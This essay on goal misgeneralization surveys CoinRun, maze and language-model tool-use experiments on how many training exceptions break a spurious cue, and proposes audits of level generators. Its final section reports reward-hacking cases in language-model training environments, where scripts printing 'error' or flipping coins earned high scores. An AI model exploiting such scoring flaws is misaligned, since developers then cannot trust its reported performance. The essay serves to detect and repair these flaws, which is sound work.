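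The share of exceptions alone can't explain this. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any square of a 5 by 5 region, 96% of the mazes are exceptions to the proxy "go to the corner square", which is far more than 2%. Walls change the exact figure.

However, the exceptions reduce the reward only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a mouse that goes to the corner first and then walks ten extra steps to the cheese loses only about 1% of the reward. Even if this happened in every level, the loss would fall within a slack of 0.01.

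The region also does not rule out another proxy, in which the mouse goes to the top right part of the maze and looks for the cheese there. This plan could work in every training level as long as the cheese stays in the region, so the mouse sees few or no useful exceptions to it. The network that Mini and colleagues studied had trained with a 5 by 5 region and often but not always reached cheese outside it, so it seems to have learned something between the two goals.

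In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within a small region was enough to break the false cue. Shah and colleagues modified the game so that they could set the range of coin positions in both training and testing. They trained one agent with the coin placed randomly in the rightmost 20% of each level. According to *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from this experiment, the agent learned to get the coin wherever it was and could still dodge monsters. The recordings were randomly selected, which makes them better evidence than hand-picked ones, but the page gives no success rate. The 20% refers to the size of the region, and the share of levels with a moved coin was probably close to 100%.

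CoinRun may have needed so few exceptions because a mistake there loses the agent more reward. The same page shows that an agent trained only with coins at the end runs there and waits until the episode times out with no reward. An agent that jumps over a coin slightly before the end therefore gets nothing, whereas the mouse in the corner is only a few steps from the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* combined the two approaches by drawing its rare exceptions from corner squares of different sizes. Training on the fixed mixture gave poor results for every size, even when the square covered the whole maze, so spreading the exceptions out did not make up for their rarity.

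### Three games with a controlled share

The same paper measured the effect of α, the share of training levels that are exceptions, more systematically in three games on a 13 by 13 grid, where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. In each game, one generator makes ordinary levels and another makes exceptions. The experimenters varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on no exceptions and on only exceptions. They then tested each agent on 256 exceptions.

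The figures below are for domain randomization, which keeps drawing new levels from a fixed mixture. They are approximate because the researchers read them off a logarithmic scale.

| Game | Ordinary level | Exception | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together at a random place | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
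| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Even a small share of exceptions amounts to many levels. In the first two games, the main runs lasted 200 million timesteps, in rounds of 128 steps on each of 256 parallel copies of the game. If each copy gets a new maze every round, the agent meets about 1.56 million mazes. If 1% of them are exceptions, the agent meets about 15,600 exceptions, or two or three per round. That was roughly enough to break the false cue in Cheese on a Dish, but in Cheese in the Corner the agents still went for the corner.

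The true shares are slightly lower than the nominal ones because the cheese is unreachable in some exceptions. In Cheese in the Corner, it is unreachable in about 7% of exceptions, so a nominal share of 10% is closer to 9%.

The improvement was also gradual. The experimenters tested one agent from each training set-up in Cheese in the Corner, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed while putting the cheese in 122 different cells. Agents trained with more exceptions generally reached the cheese in more of these cells, but some had blind spots where they failed to collect it. An agent can therefore score well on average and still ignore the cheese in some places, like the mouse that ignores half of the exceptions.

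On the same games, methods that pick out levels where the agent falls far short of the best return usually needed fewer exceptions.

### A language model that searches without need

A recent experiment on a language model found a much higher threshold. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths questions, which usually benefit from Python. In the basic set-up, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools the model used.

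The researchers then added a cue to the factual questions, an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. This instruction has no bearing on whether a search is needed. To test whether the trained model had linked it to searching, they compared how often the model searched on maths questions with and without the instruction.

They varied the correlation, which is the fraction of training questions with the cue that were paired with the search tool. At 100%, every question with the cue was factual. At 50%, the cue carried no information about the type of question. The table shows how many percentage points the search rate rose when the cue was added to questions from two collections of maths problems.

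| Correlation in training | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

At a correlation of 80%, one in five questions with the cue was an exception, and the model still learned the false link. At 70%, the link had almost vanished. The cue was useless at 50%, so the 2.1 points there give an idea of the noise, and the drop from 11.7 to 0.0 is much larger.

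But the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak. Yang and colleagues trained one model per setting, with one random seed, and varied the correlation for only one cue. Each run had 30 training steps of 64 questions, or roughly two passes through the 1,000 examples. Another seed or a longer run could change where the drop occurs, and the researchers leave open whether it would appear with other cues or at larger scales.

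The false link formed only for search, the tool the model had learned to use. Over training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Two other cues that suggested searching, such as a tag that looked like a web index entry, also increased searches on maths questions, by as much as 39.2 points. When the researchers instead attached cues that suggested programming to the maths questions in training, adding the cue to factual questions raised Python use by at most about 5 points, which was about the same difference as in models trained without any cue.

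The programming cues might have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the pairings. Search cues attached to maths questions produced no clear effect. Programming cues attached to factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong link therefore seems to need both a tool the model has learned to use and a cue whose meaning fits that tool. However, the comparison involves only one task the model learned and one it didn't, and the two differ in many other ways.

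This fits the results from games, where an agent has to become competent before it can pursue the wrong goal effectively. So a test early in training can miss a false cue, because the link may form only after the agent has learned the skill.

### Why the thresholds differ

The amount of reward lost to a mistake probably explains much of the gap between CoinRun and the language model. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, but a language model that searches unnecessarily can ignore the results and still answer correctly. At a correlation of 80%, the trained model answered 54.4% of the DeepMath questions correctly with the cue and 58.0% without it. The figures before training were almost the same, 54.6% and 58.2%, so the extra searches did not visibly reduce accuracy. When L is close to zero, even a large share of exceptions barely lowers the average reward.

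Yang and colleagues also subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The extra searches then fell to 0.3 points or less, although the correlation was still 100%. The reported results with this penalty cover only maths questions, so they don't show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

A cue that is easier to detect takes more exceptions to break. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids with yes-or-no values. One grid marks the cheese, but the experimenters used six identical grids to mark the dish so that it would be easier to learn. When they used only one grid for the dish, domain randomization worked fairly well even with very few exceptions. The extra grids added no information, but they made the agents much more likely to pursue the dish. The threshold of about 1% therefore depends partly on how the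 experimenters encoded the dish.

By that logic, the dish cue should have been harder to break than the corner cue, but breaking it took only a tenth as many exceptions. The difference may come from what the agents had practised. In Cheese on a Dish, the goal is placed randomly even in ordinary levels, so the mouse already knows how to reach an object anywhere in the maze and only has to switch to the right object. The mouse in Cheese in the Corner has mostly practised going to one place, so it has to learn from the exceptions both what to look for and how to get there.

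Longer training can make up for a smaller share of exceptions. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% exceptions still failed after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped failing as training continued towards 1,500 million. This agrees with the theorem, since longer training should reduce the slack. The agents may also have improved because they saw more exceptions. Assuming again one new maze per game and round, 1,500 million steps at 0.1% give about 11,700 exceptions, not far below the 15,600 from 200 million steps at 1%. At still lower shares, additional training helped less and less.

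Episode length can also limit how often an agent meets exceptions. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that collides with the agent, so shields are worth collecting only while monsters remain. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. The agent occasionally ate apples and never received a reward for a shield, so its experience contained enough information to distinguish the two. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. With the same generator and reward, an agent trained on 100-step episodes regularly met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

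The share of exceptions needed also depends on the learner's own bias. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different preferences when only the random seed changed, so a share that breaks the cue in one run may fail in another. If failures are rare, a handful of runs is too few to show that a share is safe.

These experiments don't establish a single safe percentage of exceptions. The 2% used in CoinRun would have been too low in two of the three grid games and far too low for the language model. Whether exceptions break a false cue depends on the total loss they impose on the proxy compared with the slack of the training run, and both change with the task and the learner.

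When exceptions are easy to generate, there is little reason to use only just enough to break the cue, but training only on exceptions can leave a new gap in the training levels. Training only on exceptions works well in Cheese in the Corner because the exceptions put the cheese anywhere, including the corner. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse on the ordinary levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, which they had never seen.

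## When a feature found in every level belongs to the task

Before adding exceptions to a generator, a designer has to decide which regularities need them. In every CoinRun level, the coin is at the right-hand end and a character that jumps comes back down. Nobody thinks gravity is a spurious cue, but nothing in the training levels marks the coin's position as an accident and gravity as part of the game.

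### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic might therefore deny that an agent makes any mistake when it runs past a moved coin. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent receives only levels and rewards.
2. In those levels, "go right" and "get the coin" fit the rewards equally well.
3. If two goals fit everything the agent has received equally well, learning either one is not a mistake.

If all three are true, calling the coin's position spurious expresses nothing but the designer's disappointment.

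Premise 1 is accurate for CoinRun. The network and the learning algorithm also influence which goal the agent learns, but they don't make that goal correct. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different preferences when only the random seed changed, and it would be odd to say that the seed determined which object they should seek.

Instructions can show that a feature found in every example isn't part of the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user for two values before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded, "What's 6?" The samples alone fit a rule of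 always asking something first, but the instruction rules it out, so a sceptic can't argue that the response was consistent with everything the model received.

Premise 2 holds for the standard CoinRun generator, where the distinguishing share is zero. Langosco and colleagues compare the situation to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two reward functions can be impossible to tell apart because one is a rescaled copy of the other, such as 20 points for a coin instead of 10, and confusing those does no harm. They can also be impossible to tell apart because they would lead to different behaviour only in situations that nobody has observed. CoinRun has this second, more serious problem, and studying the same levels for longer can't solve it.

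In other games, premise 2 is false. For example, the agent that hoarded shields in Shah and colleagues' monster game had enough experience to tell the goals apart. A better learner could have worked out the right goal from that experience, so the sceptic's argument doesn't apply to this agent.

Premise 3 depends on whose standard defines a mistake. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post, objects that the word "misgeneralization" suggests a learner that had the right concept and extended it badly. Evolution selected primates for leaving descendants, but the primates never had that concept, so they weren't misapplying it when they invented condoms. One reader replied that "mis" refers to the programmer's standard. A programmer whose code does Y instead of X says that it behaved incorrectly, meaning that it didn't do what she had planned. Another reader preferred "malgeneralization",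 because "misgeneralization" implies a natural, correct way to generalize.

The sceptic is right that the CoinRun agent drew no faulty conclusion from its training. But this only means that the agent isn't to blame. Its training didn't give it enough information to identify the intended goal, and its behaviour is still not what the designers wanted.

In a game, a designer can use the reward function to help decide whether a feature belongs to the task, because the code can calculate a reward in any level. It gives 0 for running past a moved coin, whatever anyone wanted. But she still needs to consult her intentions to check the code. If she accidentally rewarded touching the wall, she could recognize the error only by comparing the code with what she meant to reward. Another commenter on the same post called it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

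### What the designer has to add

"Spurious" therefore has a clear meaning only once the designer knows three things beyond the levels and rewards. The first is what she wants from the agent, which might be getting the coin or just finishing the level. The second is where she will use the agent, because a proxy does no harm in levels where the coin never moves. The third is what causes the reward, for example that touching the coin triggers it and the wall happens to be nearby.

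Researchers who test language models rely on the same kind of judgement. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, in which researchers change one property of a text and check that the model's answer stays the same. They choose a property they believe should be causally irrelevant, so the test is valid only if that belief is correct.

Some training methods try to find the relevant features automatically. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes their principle of learning only relationships that hold across all the training environments, such as news articles, encyclopedias and film subtitles. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind might reduce goal misgeneralization. But they can't do so with the standard CoinRun generator, because it puts the coin at the end of every level. However someone divides 100,000 of these levels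 into groups, "go right" holds in every group, just as gravity does. The method can reject this cue only if somebody supplies a group of levels in which going right doesn't lead to the coin.

### Does training favour simple goals?

Another possible reply to the sceptic is that one of the two goals is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, summarizes a discussion between two summer school participants, Julian and Stefan, who suspect that training selects simple goals by default.

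Julian and Stefan reason from the number of network weights that a goal fixes. If a network had only three weights, each possible network would be a point in three-dimensional space. The networks that pursue a goal would form a surface if the goal fixed one weight and a line if it fixed two. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well, and Julian and Stefan expect it to land on a surface more often than on a line.

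The CoinRun example is weak support for the idea. It compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and any goal is simpler than the same goal with an extra condition. The more important alternative is "pick up the coin" by itself, and it's much less obvious that this is more complex than going to the end.

In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Adam Shimi wondered whether an agent needs fewer exceptions when the intended goal is only slightly more complex than the proxy. If so, the CoinRun results are surprising, because running right seems much simpler than finding a coin, yet by his reading, moving 2% of the coins cut the frequency of misses to about a third.

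A commenter on Julian and Stefan's post suspected that the order in which an agent learns things matters more than how much space each goal takes up. One of the post's examples fits both ideas. In a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. The agent first learned to chop every tree it could reach, which usually destroyed the forest. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when there were few. "Chop trees" is the simpler rule, and an unskilled agent also has reason to learn it first.

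Julian and Stefan suggested training several hundred copies of a network and comparing the solutions they reach, but they hadn't run the experiment. A clear result would help predict what agents learn, but it wouldn't make the simpler goal the right one. If training does favour simple goals, designers have more reason to worry about regularities like the coin's position, because these often give the agent a simpler goal than the intended one.

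### Four tests for a constant feature

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found causal definitions of spurious correlation in only 12. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it doesn't generalize to new data. Other reasons were that a feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it could do harm (80), and that a human wouldn't use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

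A designer can ask similar questions about a feature that appears in every level:

- **The move test:** if she changed this feature and nothing else, would the reward follow it?
- **The deployment test:** will the regularity hold wherever she uses the agent?
- **The objection test:** would she object if she learned that the agent relied on it?
- **The human test:** would a competent person rely on it too?

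None of these is enough by itself. The move test can reject useful features. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. Lighting up a beach doesn't move the sea, but someone could still predict the tides fairly well from how bright the nights are.

The deployment test needs a limit on which situations count. Without one, even gravity would fail the test, because no correlation holds in every conceivable situation. Bell and Wang found that researchers who want correlations to generalize rarely specify which situations they mean.

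The objection test captures what the designer cares about, including harms that the other tests miss, but she may base her answer on a wrong guess about what the agent is doing. The human test is unreliable because people bring knowledge that the agent never had. Someone playing CoinRun for the first time may go for the coin because coins are valuable in other games. People also differ, and Bell and Wang cite research that found substantial differences in visual perception between societies.

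Here is how the four tests come out in some hard cases:

| Feature | Does the reward follow it? | Will it hold in use? | Would the designer object? | Would a person rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a platform level | No, the reward stays with the coin | Only if coins never move | Yes, if she wants the coin | Yes, until the coin comes into view |
| Key to the only chest | Partly, since there is no reward without it | Yes | No | Yes |
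| Exit always on an outer wall | No, the reward stays with the exit | Usually, in buildings | Only if the agent ignores other exits | Yes, as the first place to look |
| Gravity | No, but it changes how to get there | Yes, on Earth | No | Yes |
| Clock under a real deadline | No, if only the display changes | Yes, if the clock is accurate | Only if it replaces watching the game | Yes |

Whether reaching the end of a platform level is part of the task depends mostly on what the designer wants. If she only wants the character to finish, and the coin is just a trophy, an agent that runs past a moved coin is doing what she wants. If she wants the character to get the coin, the human test can mislead her, because a person would also run right. But the person would be looking for the coin and would stop on seeing it, so the designer has to check what the agent does once the coin is visible.

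The tests conflict most over the outer wall. Moving the exit inwards moves the reward with it, so the wall fails the move test, but an agent that ignored the wall would waste a lot of time searching. Suppose an agent has to check the cells of a 25 by 25 grid one at a time. If the exit could be anywhere, the agent checks 313 cells on average to find it. Only 96 cells lie on the edge, so an agent that knows the exit is on an outer wall checks fewer than 49 on average. The sensible compromise is to let the agent use the wall as a hint about where to look, but make sure it still takes an exit it can see in the middle of the grid.

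A designer using the move test should ask both whether a feature determines where the reward is and whether it determines how to get there. By the first question alone, gravity is no more relevant than the coin's position, because reversing gravity leaves the reward with the coin. But gravity also determines which jumps reach the coin. Moving the end wall farther right without moving the coin changes neither the reward nor the way to it.

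The clock resembles the tides. Changing the display doesn't change the deadline, but an agent that has to finish in time may need the display to decide whether to hurry. The designer would object only if the agent used the clock to replay a memorized sequence of moves, as it could in the deterministic version of Pong. None of the tests can determine from the levels alone how the agent uses the clock.

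The tests mostly give the same result for the key, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In a level with one key and one chest, an agent whose goal is to collect keys behaves just like one whose goal is to open the chest. Their behavior differs only when there is a spare key.

When the tests conflict, designers should usually use the deployment test to decide whether a regularity needs exceptions, since a proxy does no harm where it never fails. But designers often can't predict how people will use their agent. When they can't, a feature that fails the move test and that the designer would object to should have exceptions, especially if they are as easy to generate as a coin in a different place.

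### The same dispute over language data

Language researchers have debated the same problem, with words in place of coins. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, arguing that in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious. On this view, if half of all film reviews are positive, exactly half of those containing "amazing" should be too. A competent reader knows that the word can be sarcastic or follow "not", so a model should have to work out the answer from how the words combine.

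Real datasets aren't like this, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason with a simple procedure. Suppose that the people who collect reviews throw out a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing", and draw a new review each time. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is then

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this share is 50%, and with r = 0.5 it is about 67%. Collecting more reviews the same way makes the link easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%, just as generating more CoinRun levels doesn't move the coin. Gardner and colleagues tested a well-known collection of sentence pairs and found far more words linked to an answer than earlier methods would have suggested.

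Gardner and colleagues make two concessions that weaken the principle as a general definition. They say that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. They also exempt links that are almost rules of grammar. For example, a phrase that begins with "of" after the verb "have" nearly always belongs to the noun and not to the verb, so this pair of words is an excellent clue to the right answer, but they don't count it as an artifact. Their statistical test can't distinguish such links from artifacts, because a rule of grammar produces an even stronger correlation than a biased sample does. They had to use their knowledge of English to make the exception, as a CoinRun designer has to use her knowledge of the game to exempt gravity.

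*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates whether a word predicts the answer from whether changing the word would change the answer. The strict principle combines the two. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words predict the answer, but researchers want to remove only cues like "pizza".

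A word can also matter without predicting anything by itself. Take a dataset in which these four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | Positive |
| The pizza is disgusting | Negative |
| The pizza isn't delicious | Negative |
| The pizza isn't disgusting | Positive |

In four sentences that pair "is" or "isn't" with "delicious" or "disgusting", each of these words appears once in a positive sentence and once in a negative one. No word predicts the opinion alone, but swapping any of them for its opposite reverses it. Eisenstein shows that this balance requires several probabilities to take exact values, which almost never happens in real language. He recommends concentrating on words that predict the answer but don't affect it, and argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

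The coin's position is this kind of cue, since it predicts the reward but doesn't cause it. Gardner and colleagues' stricter principle doesn't transfer to these games. In Maze, the cheese is a single visible feature that predicts the reward perfectly, as it should. A generator that made each individual feature uninformative would have to do the same to the cheese.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add a distinction that helps with the key and the chest. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

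- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the answer would change if someone replaced the feature, in an example that has both the feature and the answer.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the feature would produce the answer, in an example that has neither.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, so even a perfect reader has to notice it but shouldn't decide from it alone.

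Joshi and colleagues found that the usual repairs work differently for features that belong to the task and features that don't. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, and balanced the answers so that the overlap didn't predict them. The model still did poorly on pairs that shared few words. When they repeated the experiment with a meaningless pair of exclamation marks, the model did about as well with the marks as without them. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced accuracy substantially, while erasing the exclamation marks didn't.

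A key's necessity and sufficiency are both high in levels where keys are scarce and low in levels with keys to spare. If an agent trains only on levels with scarce keys, valuing every key is correct in those levels. Hiding the keys would make the game impossible, and placing them at random wouldn't correct the agent's tendency to value every key. The designer has to vary the number of keys relative to the number needed, so that the agent trains on some levels where an extra key is worthless.

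### A written list of promises

The designer can record her decisions in a list before training. One part contains the regularities that she promises will hold wherever she uses the agent. The other contains those that the agent must not rely on, even if the current generator never breaks them. For a designer who wants a CoinRun agent to fetch coins anywhere, the list might begin like this:

| Promised | Not to rely on |
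|---|---|
| A character that jumps comes back down | The coin is at the right-hand end |
| Saws, enemies and chasms kill the character | The coin is next to a wall |
| Every level has one coin within reach | The level continues to the right of the start |
| An episode stops after 1,000 steps | A background goes with a particular coin position |

A programmer can build levels from an entry such as "the coin may be at any reachable place, including behind the start", but not from "the agent should generalize", which leaves open which levels count. Some regularities also need a frequency. If an exit will be on an outer wall in about nine buildings out of ten, the designer can write that down and have the generator put the exit elsewhere in the remaining tenth. The agent can then learn to check the outer walls first without learning that an exit can't be anywhere else.

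For each entry under "not to rely on", the designer must change the generator and check that the reward function still gives the right reward in the new levels. Each promise limits where the designer can use the agent. If somebody later wants the agent to play a version with weaker gravity, the list shows that its training never covered this and that it needs new tests first.

The designer shouldn't write the list alone, because she may not know the conditions in which others will use the agent. Bell and Wang mention a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that groups with different interests, including the intended users, should help define the conditions for testing a model. A warehouse worker may know that some doors open onto an inner courtyard, which someone who has seen only one building's floor plan probably wouldn't think of.

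The list is not an input to the CoinRun agent, so an entry has no effect until the generator follows it. A designer working with a language model can also put the list in the prompt, but still has to vary the examples. Gopher's prompt included the rule about when to answer, but its output still included a question about the value of 6.

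## Checking a generator before training

A designer who has listed what the agent must not rely on can check the generator against that list before training. A program can produce thousands of levels for this check in a small fraction of the roughly 30 hours that one training run took in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues.

The audit has four steps: reading the code that places objects, tabulating the features of sampled levels, measuring how well each feature predicts the goal, and scoring scripts that ignore the goal. Its parts come from standard statistics, the documented generators in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, and recent audits of training tasks for language models, but none of these sources describes the whole procedure.

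### Reading the placement code

For each object, the auditor finds the lines of code that set its position, number and appearance, and notes which random draws those lines use. The three grid games described earlier show what to look for.

| Game | Rule in the code | What sampled levels show | Script that exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The cheese's position uses no random draw | One cheese position in every level | Walk to the corner |
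| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish share one random draw | Both positions vary but always match | Walk to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | The counts, 3 and 10, are constants | Always fewer keys than chests | Collect every key first |

A single random draw that sets the positions of several objects is the easiest problem to miss, because each position looks random when the auditor checks it alone. Other code to look for includes draws that cover only part of the allowed range and filters that discard finished levels. For example, a generator might place the cheese anywhere but reject mazes in which the route to it exceeds 20 moves. The placement code looks harmless, but the agent never trains on longer routes.

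The auditor shouldn't trust comments in the code, since a comment such as "random position" may describe an older version. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one AI agent creates a software environment and another audits it. The auditing agent is instructed to treat the creator as adversarial and to distrust comments, claims and unverified screenshots. Its checklist includes clear task descriptions and realistic data.

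Reading the code can show that a rule has no exceptions, which sampling can't, but it's hard to foresee from the code how rules interact. Cheese in the Corner uses the same 25% chance of a wall in all its levels, yet the cheese is unreachable in about 18% of ordinary levels, where it is in a corner, and only 7% of exceptional ones. A corner cell has only two neighbours, and walls fill both about 6% of the time, whereas they fill all four neighbours of an interior cell only 0.4% of the time.

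### Tabulating sampled levels

The feature table has one row per level. Its columns should include the goal's position, colour and distance from the start, the shape of the shortest path, the number of each kind of object, the background and the difficulty. The auditor might describe the path's shape by the share of moves that go right and the number of turns.

Checking only the goal's absolute position can miss a regularity in where the generator places it. In CoinRun, the coin's distance from the start varies with the length of the level, so its coordinates would appear varied. The regularity shows up only in relative features, such as the coin's distance from the end wall or whether it lies to the right of the start.

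*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses the standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of cells in a maze. The length of the route to the cheese then determines the best possible return, as in the 5 by 5 grid, and the return is zero if no route exists. The paper uses this calculation to choose training levels, but it works equally well in an audit.

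### Measuring how well a feature predicts the goal

Entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about a feature before seeing the level. If the feature takes each of its values with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

These are the values for a goal in a 10 by 10 grid:

| Where the generator puts the goal | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Always in the same cell | 0 bits |
| In the same cell in 99% of levels, otherwise evenly over the other 99 | 0.15 bits |
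| Evenly over a 5 by 5 region in one corner | 4.64 bits |
| Evenly over all 100 cells | 6.64 bits |

Low entropy reveals a feature that never changes, but a generator with high entropy can still create a spurious cue. Goal positions in the 5 by 5 corner region have 70% of the maximum entropy, yet in the Maze experiments agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A column that records only which quarter of the grid holds the goal makes the problem visible, because its entropy is 0 bits for the corner region and 2 bits for the whole grid.

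To catch a shared draw, the auditor needs the mutual information between the goal and another feature, which is the drop in uncertainty about the goal once the feature is known:

I = H(goal) − H(goal given the feature).

Suppose the generator always puts the cheese and the dish in the same cell, one of 100. The cheese's position has 6.64 bits of entropy, which falls to 0 once the dish's position is known, so the dish's position provides all 6.64 bits of information about where the cheese is. If the generator placed the two independently, the dish's position would provide none.

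A small sample can badly inflate the mutual information calculated directly from the levels. In 300 levels, the dish is in each cell only about three times, so the cheese can appear in only about three places for each dish position, even if the two are unrelated. The calculation would then give about 4.6 bits when the true value is zero. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the dish column among the levels and repeat the calculation. A real link gives a clearly higher value than the shuffled columns do. Often a simpler check is to add a yes-or-no column, such as "cheese and dish in the same cell", and count how many levels are marked yes.

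### How many levels to sample

If a share α of levels break a rule, the chance that n sampled levels contain no exception is (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1% and n = 300,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a sample of 300 levels contains no exception, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that exceptions make up no more than 1% of the generator's levels. Ruling out a share above 0.1% takes 3,000 levels, and ruling out a share above α takes about 3/α.

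Finding a few exceptions doesn't show whether there are enough of them either. Three exceptions in 300 levels suggest a share of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. That whole range is below the roughly 10% that agents needed in Cheese in the Corner, but it includes the roughly 1% they needed in Cheese on a Dish.

The 95% confidence level applies to one rule chosen in advance. If an auditor tests 20 rules that each have exceptions in 1% of levels, on average one of them will show no exceptions in 300 levels. A rule that somebody notices while browsing the table needs to be tested on a fresh sample of levels.

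### Scripts that ignore the goal

The last step is to run simple policies that ignore the goal, such as "always go right", on the sampled levels. The useful number is each policy's average return divided by the best average return a solver finds.

In the ordinary levels of Cheese in the Corner, a script that walks to the corner gets the cheese about 82% of the time. The cheese is unreachable in the other 18% of levels, so the solver does no better, and the ratio of the script's success rate to the solver's is 100%. The ratio is much lower when the cheese can be anywhere. In an open 13 by 13 grid, the corner is on average 12 moves from a random starting cell, and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of the other 168 cells. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there therefore reaches the cheese in only 12/168, or about 7%, of levels.

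The script must play competently, because otherwise a low score doesn't rule out a spurious cue. In CoinRun, a character that holds "right" and runs into the first saw earns 0, even though the coin is at the end of every level. The best remedy is to change the solver's target, for example from the cheese to the corner of a maze, so that it plans a route to the corner just as competently. This is harder in a platform game, where the planner has to handle jumps and moving enemies. A crude script is still informative when it scores well, as JERK did in Sonic without looking at the screen.

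The solver must also follow the game's rules for ending an episode. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so the solver in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats the dish as a wall when the dish and cheese are apart. In Keys and Chests, with three of one item and ten of the other, the solver compares 21,600 plans. This is the product of 720 ordered ways to pick three of the ten, 6 ways to order the scarce items, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that a key is always available for the next chest.

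A proxy can also have a high ratio despite wasting many steps, because a discount factor near 1 barely penalizes delay. Suppose a level has three chests and ten keys, seven of them spare, and the best plan opens the chests on steps 10, 20 and 30. With γ = 0.999, this earns 2.94. A script that collects all ten keys first might open the chests on steps 60, 65 and 70 and still earn 2.81, or 96% of the best return. The auditor should therefore also record the number of steps.

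### Scripted checks on language-model tasks

The closest published practice comes from training language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments that reward a language model for work such as writing software. They recommend that "constant, empty, always-fail and do-nothing policies should score approximately zero", and that developers test this automatically.

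Several of their environments had not met this standard. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. A submission that printed "error" for every program scored 75% as much as the best honest one, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. Another task was to write a graphics driver, and failure was the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. The top three submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, against 0.37 for the best honest driver, and about 80% of each one's score came from always reporting failure.

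The 93% works much like the fixed coin in CoinRun: it is a regularity in the collection of cases that earns reward without the intended skill. One of the repairs that Zarov and colleagues list is to score with Youden's J,

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

A driver that rejects everything gets 93% of such cases right, but its J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Flipping a coin also gives a J of 0 on average.

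An audit needs to test scripts that answer at random as well as scripts that always give the same answer. Testing only constant answers would have missed a fault in a cryptography task. The task's scoring multiplied the shares of correct responses for the two possible answers, which gives 0 for a constant answer but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation, a coin-flipping script scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial reference program.

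The target of zero doesn't transfer directly to games, because a script that checks the outer walls first should find many exits if most exits are in the outer walls. The warning sign is a script that nearly matches the solver by using something on the designer's "not to rely on" list.

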